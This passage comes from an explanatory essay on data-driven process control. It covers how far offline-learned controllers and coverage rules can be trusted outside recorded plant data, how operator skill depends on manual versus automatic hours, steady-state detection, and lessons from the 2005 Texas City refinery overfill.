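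The penalty could also do harm. With the squared-exponential critic at κ = 0, all 15 runs failed with or without the penalty. The temperature never exceeded 359.6 K without it, but every run with it ended in thermal runaway, with peaks between 386 and 553 K. The controller had reached states where the critic predicted nearly the same return for every move, so the autoencoder's penalty determined which move it chose. But the autoencoder is also a learned model, and it was scoring states outside its training data.

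At κ = 3, the squared-exponential critic shows the opposite problem. After the first 20 hours, the controller was outside the data in only 0.6% of steps. Yet it settled 2.0 K above the temperature setpoint, compared with a median offset of 0.08 K in the recorded runs, and its initiator feed was 1.32 kg an hour instead of the typical 1.77 kg. The distance rule classified this operation as familiar even though it differed from the recorded runs.

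The reward function hardly discouraged a lasting temperature offset. By its formula, a 2 K offset lowers the reward by about 1.3% from its on-target value. The Gaussian-process critics also had no record of accumulated past error, which a PID controller uses to remove a lasting offset. The critic may have predicted the reward quite accurately, but even at a state well inside the coverage region, it would be valid only for a product that tolerates a 2 K offset.

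Held-out accuracy did not predict the controllers' behaviour either. The Matérn and squared-exponential critics explained 97.8% and 97.9% of the variation in returns on held-out runs. With κ between 0.5 and 2, the Matérn controllers spent no late steps outside the data, while the squared-exponential controllers typically spent all of them there. At the steady states that the squared-exponential controllers reached with κ = 0.5, the best-looking move had a predicted return 200 to 400 units above those of the recorded moves. The standard deviation of that prediction was about 200, against less than 30 for the recorded moves. The optimizer could have produced this pattern by picking out prediction errors or by finding a real improvement. Actual rewards at this setting were high, but the coolant temperature jumped by several kelvin every half-hour, which the reward function did not penalise.

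The study used one simulator and one starting state, and only the measurement noise varied between runs. Chan and colleagues did not test disturbances or a reactor whose properties had changed. They chose κ = 3 using the same three noise sequences they report results on. The decision-tree critics received accumulated errors as inputs while the Gaussian processes did not, and the two Gaussian processes differed in training as well as kernel. The differences between critics therefore have several possible causes.

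### Comparing coverage rules on known functions

Benchmark functions allow a more direct test because their true values are known everywhere. Zhu and Burer ran 37,800 experiments on seven functions with two to ten variables. In each, they drew 500 to 1,500 sample points, sometimes added noise, and trained a random forest, a boosted-tree model or a neural network. An optimizer then searched for the model's minimum inside a box, a convex hull, an isolation-forest region or Zhu and Burer's extended hull, which also limits the predicted outcome. The relevant error is the gap between the predicted and true values at the point the optimizer chose.

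The table gives each rule's median error when the samples were spread uniformly. The error with a box is 1.00 for every function, so a figure below 1.00 is better than the box.

| Function | Convex hull | Isolation forest | Extended hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Griewank | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Peaks | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| Powell | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Qing | 0.61 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
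| Quintic | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Rastrigin | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The hull usually helped, but it reduced the error by 3% or less on three of the functions. The isolation forest is meant to exclude sparse areas, yet it increased the error by 47% on Peaks. A coverage rule only limits where the optimizer can search. If the model's error is uneven inside the allowed region, the limit can move the optimizer from a point where the model is fairly accurate to one where it is less accurate.

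The extended hull did best on six of the seven functions, and on all seven when the samples clustered around the true minimum. Much of its advantage probably comes from checking the prediction as well as the location. But this check can also worsen the optimizer's result. On Rastrigin with clustered samples, the best reported value was 54% further from the true minimum than with a box.

The Rastrigin function also shows that a model can be inaccurate even where it has data. The function has many small peaks and pits, and a modest sample cannot capture them all. On new points drawn the same way as the training data, the neural networks explained 4% of the variation on average, and the best of the three model types explained 42%. A coverage rule cannot help much when the model has not learned the function.

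Other results support limits based on distance. When Zhu and Burer enlarged the extended hull by a margin, the error rose in nearly every group of experiments. On the Powell function with uniform samples, it rose from 0.09 to 0.44 with a margin of 5% of the domain's diameter, and to 0.86 with 10%. In another 900 experiments, on a smooth function of 20 variables, the ordinary hull cut the error to 0.09 of the box's error, and the extended hull cut it to 0.01. This benefit is much larger than on most of the smaller problems, but it comes from a single function and one type of model.

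### What theory guarantees inside a hull

Theory also gives some reason to trust a neural network between its data points. In *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) trained value functions on a simple task in which software moves along a line towards a goal. Errors tended to be low inside the convex hull of the data and near its edges, and larger further out. They also tested a simulated maze, removing two small patches of data from the route to the goal. Three leading methods that keep close to the data then failed, although there were recorded paths nearby. The researchers argue that such methods make too little use of a network's ability to fill small gaps.

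Their main theorem puts a limit on how fast a learned value can change with distance from the data. Let x be a new pair of state and move, p the nearest recorded pair, and d the distance between them. Then

|Q̂(x) − Q̂(p)| ≤ C (√m · √d + 2d)

where Q̂ is the learned function, C is a constant and m is the smaller of the lengths of the vectors x and p. The proof applies to very wide networks under an idealised description of training.

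The theorem compares the learned value at x with the learned value at p, so it does not directly bound the error against the true function Q. That error has three parts:

|Q̂(x) − Q(x)| ≤ |Q̂(x) − Q̂(p)| + |Q̂(p) − Q(p)| + |Q(p) − Q(x)|

The theorem limits only the first part. The second part is the model's error at the recorded point, and the third is how much the true value changes between the two points. If a reaction ignites between p and x, the third part can be large even if the learned function is smooth.

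The bound also depends on distance, which hull membership indicates only roughly. In the imaginary distillation column from the previous section, the empty middle D is inside the hull but 0.33 from the nearest record on the scaled axes. A state at A's feed rate and 5.3 bar is just outside the hull but only 0.04 from A's records. The theorem gives a much tighter bound for the second state.

In *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) extend this work to a margin around the hull. They split the error in training a value function into two parts. One comes from having few records and shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of records for a pair of state and move. The other comes from overestimating moves outside the data and grows with the distance between the policy's moves and the recorded ones. They also warn that a method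 that penalises unfamiliar moves too heavily can underestimate good ones. Their method corrects for this by pulling the value of an unrecorded move towards that of a recorded neighbour.

They call generalisation within the hull and its margin safe, meaning that learned values there stay bounded and change continuously, but such values can still be wrong. Their argument for borrowing a neighbour's value assumes that the neighbour is close enough for the true values to be similar. Historian data cannot confirm this in a gap where the plant has never operated.

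### Why dense data can still mislead

The theorems assume that the model has learned the right relationship at the recorded points. Feedback control can prevent this even where the data are plentiful. Siang and colleagues repeat an example that John MacGregor and colleagues published in 1991. In a distillation column, part of the condensed overhead product, called reflux, flows back into the top. More reflux makes the product purer. But a controller or an operator adds reflux when purity is low and cuts it when purity is high. The historian therefore shows high reflux alongside low purity, and a model fitted to those records can wrongly predict that more reflux lowers purity.

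A little algebra shows how this happens. Let y be the change in purity from its normal value, u the change in reflux, and w the effect of some unmeasured disturbance, such as a change in the feed. Once the column has settled,

y = b·u + w

where b is positive. A simple controller moves reflux in proportion to the purity error, so u = −k·y. Rearranging the second equation gives y = −u/k. Every record lies on this line, whose slope depends on the controller and not at all on b.

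Suppose one extra tonne an hour of reflux raises purity by 0.5 percentage points, and the controller adds 2 tonnes an hour for each point that purity falls. When a disturbance would otherwise cut purity by one point, the controller raises reflux by 1 tonne an hour and purity ends up 0.5 points low. When the opposite disturbance occurs, the controller lowers reflux by 1 tonne an hour and purity ends up 0.5 points high. A line fitted to these records has a slope of −0.5, although the true slope is +0.5.

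An optimizer using that line to raise purity would cut reflux by 1 tonne an hour and predict a gain of 0.5 points. Without a favorable disturbance, purity would instead fall by 0.5 points. None of the coverage rules, not even the extended hull, would flag the prediction, because the plant has often run at this reflux and this purity together. Testing on held-out records would not reveal the error either, since they come from the same controller and lie on the same line. The model stops predicting well when the optimizer takes over the choice of reflux from the old controller.

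Recording the order of events helps if the state includes whatever prompted each move. It also helps if the same state has led to different moves, as it could in the reactor data, where the controllers' tuning varied. Siang and colleagues advise engineers to use the stored controller modes to find which data come from feedback control. Engineers can then use identification methods designed for such data or arrange a step test, in which they deliberately change an input and watch the response. Data from manual mode can have the same problem, because operators also respond to low purity by adding reflux.

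Long steady periods cause a different difficulty. For dynamic models, Siang and colleagues recommend removing long stretches in which nothing has disturbed the process, since these contain no useful information about its dynamics. They cite an older description of industrial data as "data-rich but information-poor". The standard error of a fitted slope makes the reason clear:

standard error = σ / (s·√n)

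Here σ is the size of the noise, s is how widely the input varied, and n is the number of independent records. If the input varies a tenth as much, estimating its effect equally well takes a hundred times as many records.

In the imaginary column, the plant spent 12,000 hours at A, its normal rate, and 300 hours at B, the winter turndown. Suppose reflux varied ten times as much at B, for reasons unrelated to purity. With equal noise, B's 300 hours would contain as much information about the effect of reflux as 30,000 hours at A. A passes the 500-hour density threshold from the previous section and B fails it, although the model would estimate the effect of reflux more precisely at B.

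Records also go out of date when a plant changes. Siang and colleagues cite a 2010 survey of Japanese plants that found maintenance, rather than accuracy, was the most pressing problem with models that estimate product quality. In the imaginary column, a density threshold still counts all 4,000 hours of the old campaign at C, however much the column has changed since.

### Evidence from working plants

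There is less published evidence from real plants than from simulations. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of cooling and workload control, finds that deployment has lagged behind algorithm development and that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy actually saved.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe an early industrial case in *DeepThermal*. They trained a simulator and a policy on one to two years of records from coal-fired power stations in China, leaving out very old data because the equipment had changed and worn. After processing, the data had 100 to 170 state variables, 30 to 50 control variables and one to two million records. They argue that a model can do reasonably well with few records if the pattern is easy to learn, so they did not treat sparse data as proof of an inaccurate model. They also argue that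 a model can fit poorly for reasons other than a lack of data.

They therefore used two filters on the simulator's output. The first adds small random changes to a state and move, measures how much the prediction varies, and discards the prediction if it varies too much. The second estimates the density of the data and reduces the reward for predictions in sparse areas without discarding them. On a benchmark with a simulated running robot, a loose density cut-off worked better for simulators that had learned the dynamics well, and a stricter one worked better for those that had not.

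DeepThermal went into use at four power stations. At the Nanning station, the team reported maximum gains in combustion efficiency of 0.31 to 0.52 percentage points over about an hour at three loads. Operators made the recommended changes themselves, so they could have declined any that looked wrong. The trials compared each unit with its own starting condition and had no parallel unit to rule out other causes. The gains suggest that the complete system was useful, but the trials did not isolate the effect of the density filter.

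*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The experiments saved about 9% and 13% of energy at two commercial facilities. One of the difficulties was learning from recorded data. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes filling gaps in the record with simulated data for conditions that the company's data centres could experience but have not yet.

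In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) went further and had a controller trained on recorded data directly run the air-cooling units of a large commercial data centre. The records covered only a narrow range because conventional controllers had produced them. The team built some physics into the model rather than only holding the policy to that range. One part of the model predicts the server room's temperatures forwards in time, another predicts them backwards, and training penalises disagreement between the two. The model's structure also reflects which sensors are near which cooling units. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the system cut cooling energy by 14% to 21% without breaking a safety or operating limit.

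This is the best field evidence that a model can be useful beyond a narrow record, but it does not show how often the controller left the recorded range or how accurate the model was when it did. Plant engineers can find out how accurate the model is in a particular state only by making a small deliberate move there and comparing the predicted and actual responses.

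## Hours in automatic and hours in manual

The experience premise is that a crew gains experience of a plant state by being present while the plant runs in it. Engineers can check part of this against the historian, because the stored controller modes help to show whether an operator or a controller was making the adjustments. Evidence on whether an operator learns much by watching a controller make them comes instead from experiments on people.

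### Tracing a valve back to whoever set it

The mode of a single loop often does not show who was in control, because one controller can set another's target. For example, a temperature controller at the bottom of a distillation column may set the target for a steam-flow controller, which moves the valve. This arrangement is called a cascade. When the flow controller is in cascade mode, the operator chooses only the temperature. In automatic mode the operator chooses the steam flow, and in manual the valve opening.

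The operator can also put the temperature controller in manual and leave the flow controller in cascade. The temperature controller's output is the steam-flow setpoint, so the operator then chooses the steam flow. The historian stores "manual" for the temperature loop even though the flow controller is still moving the valve.

Desborough and Miller explain in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* that model predictive control (MPC), the usual form of APC, typically adjusts the setpoints of existing PID controllers. Those controllers stay out of manual, and their mode may appear as automatic, cascade or remote, depending on the control system. Engineers therefore need the status of the whole APC application and of each variable in it, since an operator can drop one variable and leave the others running.

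To find out who was controlling a valve at a given minute, an engineer can start at the valve and work upwards:

1. If the valve's own controller was in manual, the operator set the opening.
2. If it was in automatic with a local setpoint, the operator set the target.
3. If it was in cascade, the engineer repeats the check on the controller that supplied the setpoint.
4. If the setpoint came from APC, the engineer checks that the application was on, that it was using this variable, and that the variable's limits left it room to move.

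The limits matter because an operator can narrow them until APC has no room to make adjustments. Desborough and Miller report that up to 30% of MPC controllers were out of action, and that operators had made a similar share ineffective by clamping limits.

The table shows how this might look at one minute on the imaginary column from the earlier sections.

| Loop | Stored mode | APC status | Who or what decides |
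|---|---|---|---|
| Feed flow | Automatic | Not part of APC | The operator chooses the flow |
| Reflux flow | Remote | On, free to move | APC chooses the flow |
| Steam flow | Remote | On, limits 11.9 to 12.0 tonnes an hour | The operator in effect chooses the flow |
| Pressure | Automatic | Dropped by the operator | The operator chooses the pressure |
| Bottom level | Manual | Not part of APC | The operator chooses the valve opening |

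"Automatic" and "manual" would be equally misleading as a single label for the whole column. Controllers are moving four of the five valves, but APC is making only one of the five decisions. The operator is moving one valve by hand and choosing the targets for three other loops. The label would probably be "automatic", because the APC application is on and four of the five loops are out of manual.

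### How much of the record is manual

Most published figures on manual operation are old, and they measure different things. Around 2000, Honeywell classified 26,000 PID controllers from many continuous industries. A paper by Desborough and Miller of Honeywell reports that 36% were classed as open loop, meaning that the controller was in manual, or its output was stuck at a limit, for more than 30% of the data. Elsewhere, the same paper says that operators had taken almost 30% of controllers out of automatic control.

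Nash (2020), in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights*, gives a lower figure from 116 plants: 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode, and another 5% were occasionally outside it. Nash compares this with a 1993 claim that operators ran more than 30% of controllers in manual, and infers a large improvement. That may be right, but Nash acknowledges that the 1993 figure was anecdotal. The 116 plants were also customers of Nash's company, which sells loop-monitoring software, so they may take more care of their loops than most plants do. Also, "outside normal mode" is not quite the same as "in manual", because a loop designed for cascade is outside its normal mode when it runs in plain automatic.

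Even at the lower figure of 14%, a single label cannot describe a whole plant. In a plant with 1,000 loops, 140 would spend most of their time outside their normal mode, while the other 860 would mostly run as designed.

For APC, Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites an average uptime of 86% in a Shell survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. At those rates, a unit running continuously for a year would spend about 1,230 or 2,010 hours without APC. The article also estimates that 25% of MPC applications fail within months of commissioning and another 40% within about three years. A ten-year record from one unit may therefore contain several years with APC and several without, so engineers have to check the control modes for each period.

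When APC is off, the basic controllers usually stay in automatic, so those hours don't count as hand control. Hours in manual can also include very little practice. Desborough and Miller found that many loops in manual were obsolete or had a fault that kept them out of automatic, and that others, such as a bypass used only at start-up, were in their normal mode. If an operator set a bypass valve to 0% three years ago and nobody has touched it since, the historian holds about 26,000 hours in manual but only one adjustment. The controller output shows how often operators made adjustments, because in manual it changes only when somebody moves it.

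Cluster A, which represents the imaginary column running at its normal rate, has 12,000 hours. If APC was on for 86% of them, it was off for 1,680. Suppose the reflux valve was in manual for 60 of those hours, and operators were actively adjusting it for 20. Shared equally among five crews, that gives each crew four hours of practice at the best-covered state in the record.

Operators can also be actively working on a loop during its hours in automatic. Desborough and Miller describe operators changing setpoints, switching modes, moving valves directly and adjusting APC limits hundreds of times in a shift. The control system's event log records most of these actions, so an engineer can distinguish a night of frequent setpoint changes from one when nobody adjusted the loop.

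### States that only a controller has run

Controllers may also move the plant into states where operators would not have held it. Desborough and Miller describe commercial MPC as a tool for pushing a process against its constraints, and the *Oil & Gas Journal* article gives this as the main source of the profit from MPC.

The reasoning depends on how steadily the plant runs. Suppose the vapour flow in the column must stay below 100% of some limit, and the engineers want the average to sit three standard deviations below it:

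average = limit − 3 × standard deviation

If the flow has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points when operators choose the setpoints, the average has to be 94%. If APC cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 points, the average can rise to 98.5%. With normally distributed variation, the column spends about 500 of every 1,000 hours above 98.5% under APC, compared with about 12 hours of brief excursions without it. A density threshold would count the region near the limit as well covered, although no operator had ever held the column there.

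These numbers are invented, and neither source measured how close plants run to their limits with and without APC. Operators' habits may partly offset the effect. Nash writes that they tend to switch critical loops to manual at or near a constraint because they feel safer when they are in control. According to Oil & Gas Journal, they also adjust or quickly shut off an MPC controller that pushes against constraints they do not understand. Some of the hours near a limit may be manual, but an operator who takes over there may do so to back away from the limit. Only a count of modes and valve movements in that region would show how long operators stayed there.

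The HOFLON reactor data are an extreme case because they contain no manual operation. Durkin and colleagues say their controller is needed because expert operators are retiring and taking their unwritten knowledge of start-ups and grade changes with them. But two automatic controllers ran all 100 simulated start-ups in the training data, a total of 10,000 hours. One adjusted the initiator feed according to the error in polymer concentration, and the other adjusted the coolant according to the error in temperature.

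Each row of the data set holds a run number, the time, the process state, the control errors, the two moves and the reward, but not the controller mode or the operator, so a coverage region drawn from these rows would look the same if experts had made every move. Durkin and colleagues suggest that HOFLON could automate transitions beyond current expert capability, but the best runs it beat were made by automatic controllers, not experts. This doesn't count against HOFLON as a control method. Chan and colleagues say that operators still largely drive real start-ups, so a working plant's record could contain far more manual operation than the benchmark does.

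### Controlling a system and watching it

In the late 1970s, Kessel and Wickens (*The Internal Model*) tested whether people learn more about a system by controlling it or by watching an autopilot control it. Participants sat at a small screen where a cursor had to follow a target moving in two dimensions. In the manual condition, they steered the cursor with a stick while a disturbance pushed it around. In the automatic condition, a simulated autopilot steered it with a delay and a little random error.

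The system's dynamics sometimes changed abruptly. Before the change, moving the stick affected both the cursor's speed and its acceleration. Afterwards it affected mainly the acceleration, so whoever was steering had to think further ahead to keep the cursor from overshooting. Participants pressed a trigger when they noticed a change, and if they didn't within six seconds, the system returned to normal.

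The paper's method section lists 18 male students, although its abstract says 16. The statistics fit 18, or six in each of three groups. One group controlled for three days and then watched for three, another did the reverse, and the last watched for all six. Each three-day block began with a day of training. On test days each person completed 15 trials of 150 seconds, with about five changes in each. In ten of these trials they also had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred with the other hand.

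Kessel and Wickens measured speed as the delay before the trigger press. For accuracy they used the area under a curve that sets correct detections against false alarms, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. They also combined the two:

score = 10 × area − delay in seconds

Someone with an area of 0.95 and a delay of 3 seconds would score 6.5.

In the first block, the people controlling detected the changes faster and more accurately than the people watching. Differences that large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments. The second task made detection worse for both groups, more so for those controlling.

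The second block tested what students carried over from the first. Those who had spent three days controlling were reliably better at watching than students who had just started to watch. Three days of watching gave no reliable benefit, even to students who kept watching. Students who switched from watching to controlling did much better than beginners on the first test day, but the advantage had disappeared by the second day and was not statistically reliable over both days together. With only six people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

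*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reports that Kessel and Wickens removed the control stick's resistance and found that detection did not suffer. They had first attributed the advantage of controlling to the feel of the stick, which would have made the result nearly irrelevant to a control room, where an operator opens a valve with a mouse or keyboard. Their first paper on the subject, *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977), offers another explanation, that people who are controlling know exactly what they put into the system and can compare it with what comes out. They can also make a move to see what happens, which a watcher cannot do.

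This second explanation does apply to a plant. In the reflux example from the previous section, an operator watching the trends would see the same misleading link between high reflux and low purity that appears in the historian data. An operator who increases reflux by a tonne an hour in manual, then waits without moving the valve again, has a much better chance of seeing that reflux raises purity.

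Even so, a cursor that responds within seconds is a poor stand-in for a column that takes hours to settle. The experiment also measured only how well people noticed a change, not whether watchers could bring a disturbed system back under control. That ability is the part of operator familiarity that matters most when an optimizer stops.

### Mixed results from automated flight

Experiments with aircraft simulators have given conflicting results on whether people detect failures better under manual control. Gawron describes a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft in zero visibility. They took longer to detect a failure when they were controlling the failed axis themselves, and every failure they missed was on an axis under manual control. Wickens and Kessel note that Ephrath attributed a similar earlier result largely to the workload of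 flying by hand. In a 1996 study by Parasuraman and colleagues, by contrast, participants detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they handled the engine task manually and fewer than 40% when they monitored an automated system.

A suggestion by William Rouse, quoted by Gawron, could reconcile these findings. He suggested that manual control helps if it supplies useful cues and leaves the operator enough attention to notice them, but otherwise only adds work.

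In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), 20 licensed pilots flew a simulated light aircraft both by hand and on autopilot, with two faults that developed gradually. The pilots noticed a failing engine after about 20 seconds in either mode. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 spotted it from an engine gauge, perhaps because they had more time to scan the instruments.

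The other fault was ice, which made the aircraft pitch up and did not show directly on any display. Pilots noticed it after an average of 70 seconds when flying by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). On autopilot, eight of the 20 noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two by hand. Those two seem to have been correcting for the ice without realising it. The autopilot was also correcting for it, which moved the control column. Pilots who kept their hands on the column noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average than those who did not.

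A plant controller can hide a fault in the same way. If a heat exchanger slowly fouls, the controller holds the temperature at its setpoint by opening the steam valve further, perhaps from 38% to 60% over several weeks. The temperature trend stays flat and the fault shows only in the controller output. An operator may learn something from those weeks by watching the output, but will probably learn nothing about the fouling from the temperature alone.

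Most of these experiments compare how well people notice a fault in each mode and provide little evidence about what people remember afterwards. One exception in Gawron's review is a study of 30 maritime students by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000). Some had a system that diagnosed faults for them, while others had to enter readings before they received the same advice. Students with the fully automatic system took more incorrect actions. After the researchers removed both systems, the students who had entered readings approached problems in a more structured way.

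### Loss of skill on a debutanizer

The experiment most like a working control room took place at Lamar University in Texas. The Center for Operator Performance commissioned it, and the center's founder, Dave Strobhar, described the results in a Chemical Processing interview, *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023). James Henry of Lamar trained engineering students for about three weeks to use a distributed control system to run a debutanizer, a distillation column that separates butane and lighter substances from heavier ones. The students then spent periods of different lengths with APC on or off.

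After one week with APC on, the students had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60% to 30%. Accuracy then levelled off, and students who had APC on for three to six weeks did no worse than those who had it on for two.

On a continuously running plant, two weeks with APC on would add 336 hours to the record, or 20,160 points on a one-minute grid. The data would become denser over those two weeks, while the skill of people like these students would halve. After six weeks, the region would have 1,008 more hours of data than at the start, and accuracy would still be about 30%.

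The interview is weak evidence for the exact numbers. Strobhar does not say how many students took part, what "accuracy" measured or how much individuals varied, and there seems to be no published paper with these details. He says the students had not had to interact with the process for two weeks, but it is unclear how closely they watched the column while APC was running. If they paid it little attention, the study measured ordinary forgetting. A comparison group that stayed away from the column altogether would have helped to separate forgetting from the effect of running under APC. Skills learned in three weeks of training may also fade faster than those of someone who has run a unit for ten years. Strobhar expects working operators to show different numbers but a similar pattern, because the Center has seen this in other studies that tested both students and operators.

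Some companies had the same suspicion before there were any data and switched APC off for a week at a time so that operators could practise. Strobhar considers this expensive training, given what APC earns, and suggests that an hour per shift might work better. He also quotes an operator as saying that "APC makes good operators better and bad operators worse."

### What an hour of watching is worth

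Defenders of the experience premise can reply that operators learn from a plant in automatic, and the experiments partly support them. Kessel and Wickens's participants who only watched got better at detecting changes from one test day to the next, and they had a brief advantage when they began to control. The pilots found the engine fault as quickly on autopilot as they did when flying by hand. Operators who spend a year watching a column also see its normal trends, which they need to know to recognise abnormal ones.

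How much operators learn probably depends on what happens during those hours, and many uneventful hours may teach them less than a single pump failure. *Improving plant safety operator centric view on process safety*, an industry talk that promotes simulator training, argues that operators used to build expertise by living through many events, and that better control has made such events rarer. A promotional talk is not strong evidence, but the argument agrees with the experiments.

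The case for counting automatic hours is stronger for recognition than for prediction, because in automatic the operator sees the combined behaviour of the plant and its controller. For example, when an operator raises a temperature setpoint by 2 °C, the controller may get the column there in 20 minutes by opening the steam valve wide and then easing it back. With the controller in manual, the operator might open the valve slightly, wait two hours and end up 3 °C too high. Seeing the first response many times does little to prepare the operator for the second.

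The evidence suggests that hours in automatic do very little to prepare an operator for manual control. The watchers' early advantage lasted one test day, and by Strobhar's account the students lost half their accuracy after two weeks without handling the column. Both findings come from students, and neither gives a rate for converting hours in automatic into hours in manual. Engineers would do better to keep three separate totals for each loop: hours when an operator was moving the valve, hours when an operator was changing setpoints, and hours when nobody intervened.

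## Start-ups, upsets and gaps in the data

Operators do much of their hands-on work during transients, the periods when a plant moves between steady states, such as start-ups, grade changes and upsets. The plant spends little time in any one state during a transient, so these states lie at the sparse edges and in the gaps of a coverage region. Depending on the rule that defines the region, it may include a transient state that nobody meant to reach or exclude one that every crew has worked through by hand.

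### Telling steady operation from transients

Engineers often begin preparing historian data by labelling each period as steady or transient. *Steady and Transient State Detection* (2016) explains that they should fit steady-state models only to steady data, and models of how fast a plant changes only to transient data. Each label is only probable, because measurement noise makes readings vary slightly from one minute to the next even when the flow is steady.

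Siang and colleagues recommend the R-statistic, calculated on a key variable such as feed rate. It compares each reading's distance from a running average with its distance from the reading just before. If the signal is steady, both distances come from noise alone and the ratio is close to 1. If the signal is climbing, the average lags behind it, and the ratio rises. Turan and Jäschke (2023), in *A simple two-parameter steady-state detection algorithm*, set out the calculation, which for each new reading yₖ comes to this:

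fₖ = λ₁yₖ + (1 − λ₁)fₖ₋₁

vₖ = λ₂(yₖ − fₖ₋₁)² + (1 − λ₂)vₖ₋₁

dₖ = λ₃(yₖ − yₖ₋₁)² + (1 − λ₃)dₖ₋₁

Rₖ = (2 − λ₁)vₖ / dₖ

f is the running average of the signal, v averages the signal's squared distance from f, and d averages the squared difference between successive readings. Each λ is the weight given to the newest reading. The factor 2 − λ₁ allows for the noise in f. It is correct when v uses the distance from the previous average, fₖ₋₁, although the paper prints fₖ. The recommended values are 0.2 for λ₁ and 0.1 for the other two, and the signal counts as transient when R is above 2.

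With these values, a signal that climbs by b per reading, with noise of standard deviation σ, gives

R ≈ (σ² + 22.5b²) / (σ² + 0.5b²)

Suppose operators raise the imaginary column's rate from its normal 100 tonnes an hour to 140, with one reading a minute and noise of 0.5 tonnes an hour. R is about 9 if the move takes two hours but about 1.6 if it takes eight, in which case the test labels the whole move as steady.

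An R value below 2 is weak evidence that a plant is steady, because the test assumes steadiness unless R is high. Turan and Jäschke propose a method that starts by assuming the plant is not steady. On measurements from a laboratory rig, 81% of the operation that the R-statistic labelled steady was steady, and it found 89% of the steady operation. The corresponding figures for their method were 85% and 90%. In their simulated data, most errors came just after a transient, while the averages still included the change. Historian compression can cause further errors by making neighbouring readings too alike, which lowers d and can make steady operation look transient.

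### What crude filters remove and what upsets add

Siang and colleagues warn that simpler filters can delete useful data. An engineer who removes shutdowns by dropping every feed rate below some value also drops upsets that happened while the unit was running. Another common filter, which removes readings more than three standard deviations from the mean, works badly when a plant has several operating modes. In the imaginary column, this filter's lower limit for pressure would be about 3.21 bar. The winter turndown ran between 2.8 and 3.2 bar, so the filter would delete all 300 hours of it.

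Leaving upsets in also causes problems, especially with a convex hull. Suppose the column's pressure once shot up to 9 bar at 100 tonnes an hour and stayed there for five minutes. That adds five points to 978,000. If we draw the hull through the centres of the three clusters, the upset more than triples its area. The hull then includes 100 tonnes an hour at 7 bar, halfway between normal operation and the upset, and 120 tonnes an hour at 6.5 bar, halfway between the upset and the old high-rate campaign. Nobody has run the column in either state, and its relief valves might prevent it.

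A density threshold of 500 hours would exclude five minutes of upset from the region. But it would exclude only rare states, and a plant can run in a dangerous state quite often.

### The Texas City overfill

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a distillation column, the raffinate splitter, after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without removing any. The column overflowed, relief valves sent the liquid to a stack open to the air, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published its investigation report in 2007.

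The column was 52 metres tall, but its level transmitter measured only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. The liquid rose far above that span while the display showed a believable, slowly falling level.

| Time | Level on the display | Actual height of liquid |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 48 m |

A reading of 78% should have meant a liquid height of 2.4 metres. The CSB later calculated the actual heights and how a flooded transmitter's reading varies with liquid density, which was falling as the column heated up.

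If an engineer later drew a coverage region from these records without removing the accident, the pressure spike, which reached 4.3 bar, would probably stretch the region. Much of the other data would look ordinary. The displayed level stayed within the instrument's range, so a rule based on recorded values could not distinguish a column holding 2.4 metres of liquid from one holding 48 metres. The temperature of the liquid returning from the heater rose by about 41 °C an hour, above the procedure's limit of 28 °C an hour, but in most of the unit's recent start-ups it had risen by more than 55 °C an hour.

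The R-statistic might not have marked the period as transient either. The feed rate was about 20,000 barrels a day at 10:10 a.m. and 20,500 at 1:02 p.m. The displayed level fell from 97% to 79% between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., an average of a tenth of a percentage point a minute. With one reading a minute and noise of half a percentage point, R would have been about 1.9.

The CSB examined computer records of 19 start-ups over five years, including the one on the day of the accident. In 15 of them the liquid rose above the transmitter's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The level was above the high alarm for more than 50 hours in total, or over 3,000 records at one-minute intervals. A rule that requires ten close records would therefore easily accept such states, even if the day of the accident were deleted from the data. Only one start-up kept both level and pressure within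 their limits, and nobody investigated any of the 18 start-ups before the accident.

A policy trained by offline reinforcement learning could learn from the accident if the reward reflected the damage. It would still learn from the other start-ups that overfilling usually ends well. A coverage rule based only on states doesn't use the reward.

A mass balance would have been a better filter. Siang and colleagues advise engineers to check that the flows in and out of a unit agree. At 10:10 a.m. a faulty meter showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving the column, when the true flow was probably zero. Even with that error, the recorded inflow exceeded the outflow by 15,900 barrels a day, which adds up to about 2,000 barrels over three hours. The check would also flag a column that operators were filling properly, so an engineer would still have to look at each case.

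Engineers should keep the removed records for training people and testing alarms. The CSB's 2025 review, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, still gives process vessel overflow as an example of a recurring failure.

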